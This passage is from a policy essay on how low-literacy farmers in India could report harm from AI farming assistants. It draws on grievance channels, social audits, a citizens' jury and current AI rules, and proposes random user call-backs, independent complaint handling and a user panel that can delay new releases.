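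A person who helps others complain can also block their complaints. In 2014 cholera killed three people in a village in Madhya Pradesh. The local health worker fled, and the medical officer didn't respond to villagers who asked for help. A bricklayer reported the outbreak on CGNet Swara, whose volunteers phoned the district's chief medical officer, and doctors arrived the day after the report was published. The chief medical officer later said that the health worker had left because the disease had broken out in the low-caste quarter, and he dismissed her and the medical officer. If villagers had been able to complain only through their health worker, people outside the village might not have heard about the outbreak.

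CGNet Swara's own staff also screen complaints. They reject personal problems that don't affect other people, and ask contributors to try the official channels first. If a recording lacks details and moderators can't reach the caller, they may never publish it. Women contributed only about 12% of posts, which may reflect access to phones, confidence, or whom the volunteers approach.

Users should be able to choose among several helpers, including one who doesn't promote the assistant, or report problems without one. When a helper files a report, the user should add a few words in her own voice so that a reviewer can check the helper's version. The organisation handling complaints can also phone a random sample of the people each helper serves. If many describe problems but the helper has passed on none, the organisation should find out why.

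### Public hearings and citizens' juries

People who don't read can check official records at public hearings. In the 1990s Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan, an organisation of workers and farmers in Rajasthan, began reading wage records aloud at village meetings. Labourers could then say that they had never done the work listed or never received the pay. India's 2005 rural employment law required regular checks of this kind, known as social audits.

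The economists Farzana Afridi and Vegard Iversen studied reports from repeated social audits in Andhra Pradesh. The audits uncovered many irregularities but did little to deter new ones, and officials recovered little of the missing money. As in Uganda, public knowledge of a problem wasn't enough when those responsible faced few consequences.

A citizens' jury goes further by asking people to question experts and judge a policy. Prajateerpu, Telugu for "people's verdict", brought poor farmers in Andhra Pradesh together for a week in 2001 to consider the future of the state's farming. They watched videos of three possible futures, questioned witnesses and could propose their own. They concluded that genetically modified crops would do little to reduce malnutrition, worried about the effects of artificial fertilisers and pesticides on small farmers, and called for local self-sufficiency. One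 of them, a smallholder named Anjamma, presented the report at the UK Parliament in 2002.

Critics argued that the choice of jurors, witnesses and scenarios favoured the verdict the organisers wanted. These critics included officials at Britain's aid department, which funded programmes in the state. The organisers replied that an outside panel had overseen the process, and that they had deliberately chosen people whom policymakers usually ignore.

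Both sides were partly right. Choosing poor farmers is reasonable if the aim is to hear their objections, but their verdict can't represent the opinion of the whole state. Choosing jurors fairly also doesn't help if one side picks all the experts they hear. The jury also had no power to make the government change its plans or even respond.

### What current rules offer

Complaint rules written for AI offer little to a farmer with a burnt crop.

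Anyone with reason to believe that somebody has broken the EU AI Act can complain to the national authority that enforces it. The authority has to take complaints into account, but it doesn't have to get the problem corrected for the person who complained. Bad farming advice usually wouldn't breach the Act. The Act has stricter rules for a system that decides who gets a welfare benefit than for an assistant that only explains the benefit. It also doesn't protect a farmer in India whose assistant is used only there.

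California's SB 53 requires the state to let the public report critical safety incidents involving the most powerful AI models. These include deaths or injuries after the developer loses control of a model, and harm from risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A wrong dose on one farm wouldn't qualify, even if the assistant ran on such a model.

India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 are closer to what a farmer needs. They recommend that organisations give people a way to report harm from AI and resolve their complaints within a reasonable time, and they propose a national database of incidents. But they are voluntary, so a farmer can't use them to force an organisation to correct an error.

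| Route | Can she complain by voice? | Can she use her own language? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Depends on the national authority | Depends on the national authority |
| California's SB 53 | The law doesn't guarantee it | The law doesn't guarantee it |
| India's AI guidelines | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer |
| Madhya Pradesh's CM Helpline | Yes | Only if she speaks Hindi |

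The last route is the general helpline, which accepts complaints about anything the state government is responsible for. That should include an AI assistant that the state runs. India's National Consumer Helpline takes calls in 17 languages, but Indian consumer law excludes free services, and most farming assistants are free.

Some states go further than a helpline. Bihar passed a law in 2015 that gives complainants the right to a hearing and a decision within a fixed time. *Where Do Grievances Go?* (Video Volunteers, 2025) reports that in 2017 Bihar's system looked the most promising of those that a network of community video-makers examined. A government that funds an assistant could give the assistant's users a similar right, or write equivalent duties into the developer's contract.

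### Building oversight into an assistant

The contract could start by having an outside organisation call randomly chosen users. Suppose an assistant has harmed 200 of its 10,000 users (2%), and 1% of those harmed complain. The developer would get two complaints. If callers interviewed 300 random users, they would speak to about six who were harmed, and could estimate the rate of harm as 2%, give or take 1.6 percentage points. About half of the calls in Telangana led to a completed interview, so the callers would need to try about 630 users. As in Telangana, the developer's staff should know about the calls beforehand, and the results should go to someone who can withhold payment. Users who borrow a phone would still need home visits.

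Users also need a way to report a fault during a call. If a farmer says "this was wrong" in her own language, the assistant should ask what happened, repeat her answer back and save the recording. Pressing a key should do the same, in case the assistant mishears her. It could then give her three familiar words, such as "mango, river, goat", instead of texting her a number, so that she can ask about her report from any phone. Unlike a thumbs-down, her report should open a case that a named person has to answer by a set date. If the advice could hurt someone, the person handling the case should be able to suspend it at once while an agronomist checks it.

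The recording should go straight to the outside organisation, so the developer can't delete or reclassify it. That organisation can remove the farmer's name and disguise her voice before passing the report on. It should also publish how each case ended. Suppose 50 out of 100 complainants say the problem is solved, 10 say it isn't, and 40 can't be reached. Under the CM Helpline's rule, the success rate would be 90%. The organisation should instead report that 50% of cases are confirmed as solved and 40% are unknown.

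Finally, a panel of users could have the power to delay new versions. The outside organisation would draw its members at random from users with low literacy and pay them for their time. They would hear the new version's answers, question one expert chosen by the developer and one chosen by its critics, and vote privately by dropping stones into covered pots. If most of them found the answers hard to understand or impossible to follow, the developer couldn't release the version until it had fixed the problem and returned to the panel.

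An agronomist should have a separate veto over safety, and neither veto should delay the removal of dangerous advice. A veto could delay improvements for other users, so the contract should set a deadline for each vote. It's unclear how well such a panel would work, so a funder could try it first with releases in one language. The funder should record what the panel blocked, what the developer changed as a result, and whether more farmers then passed a teach-back test.
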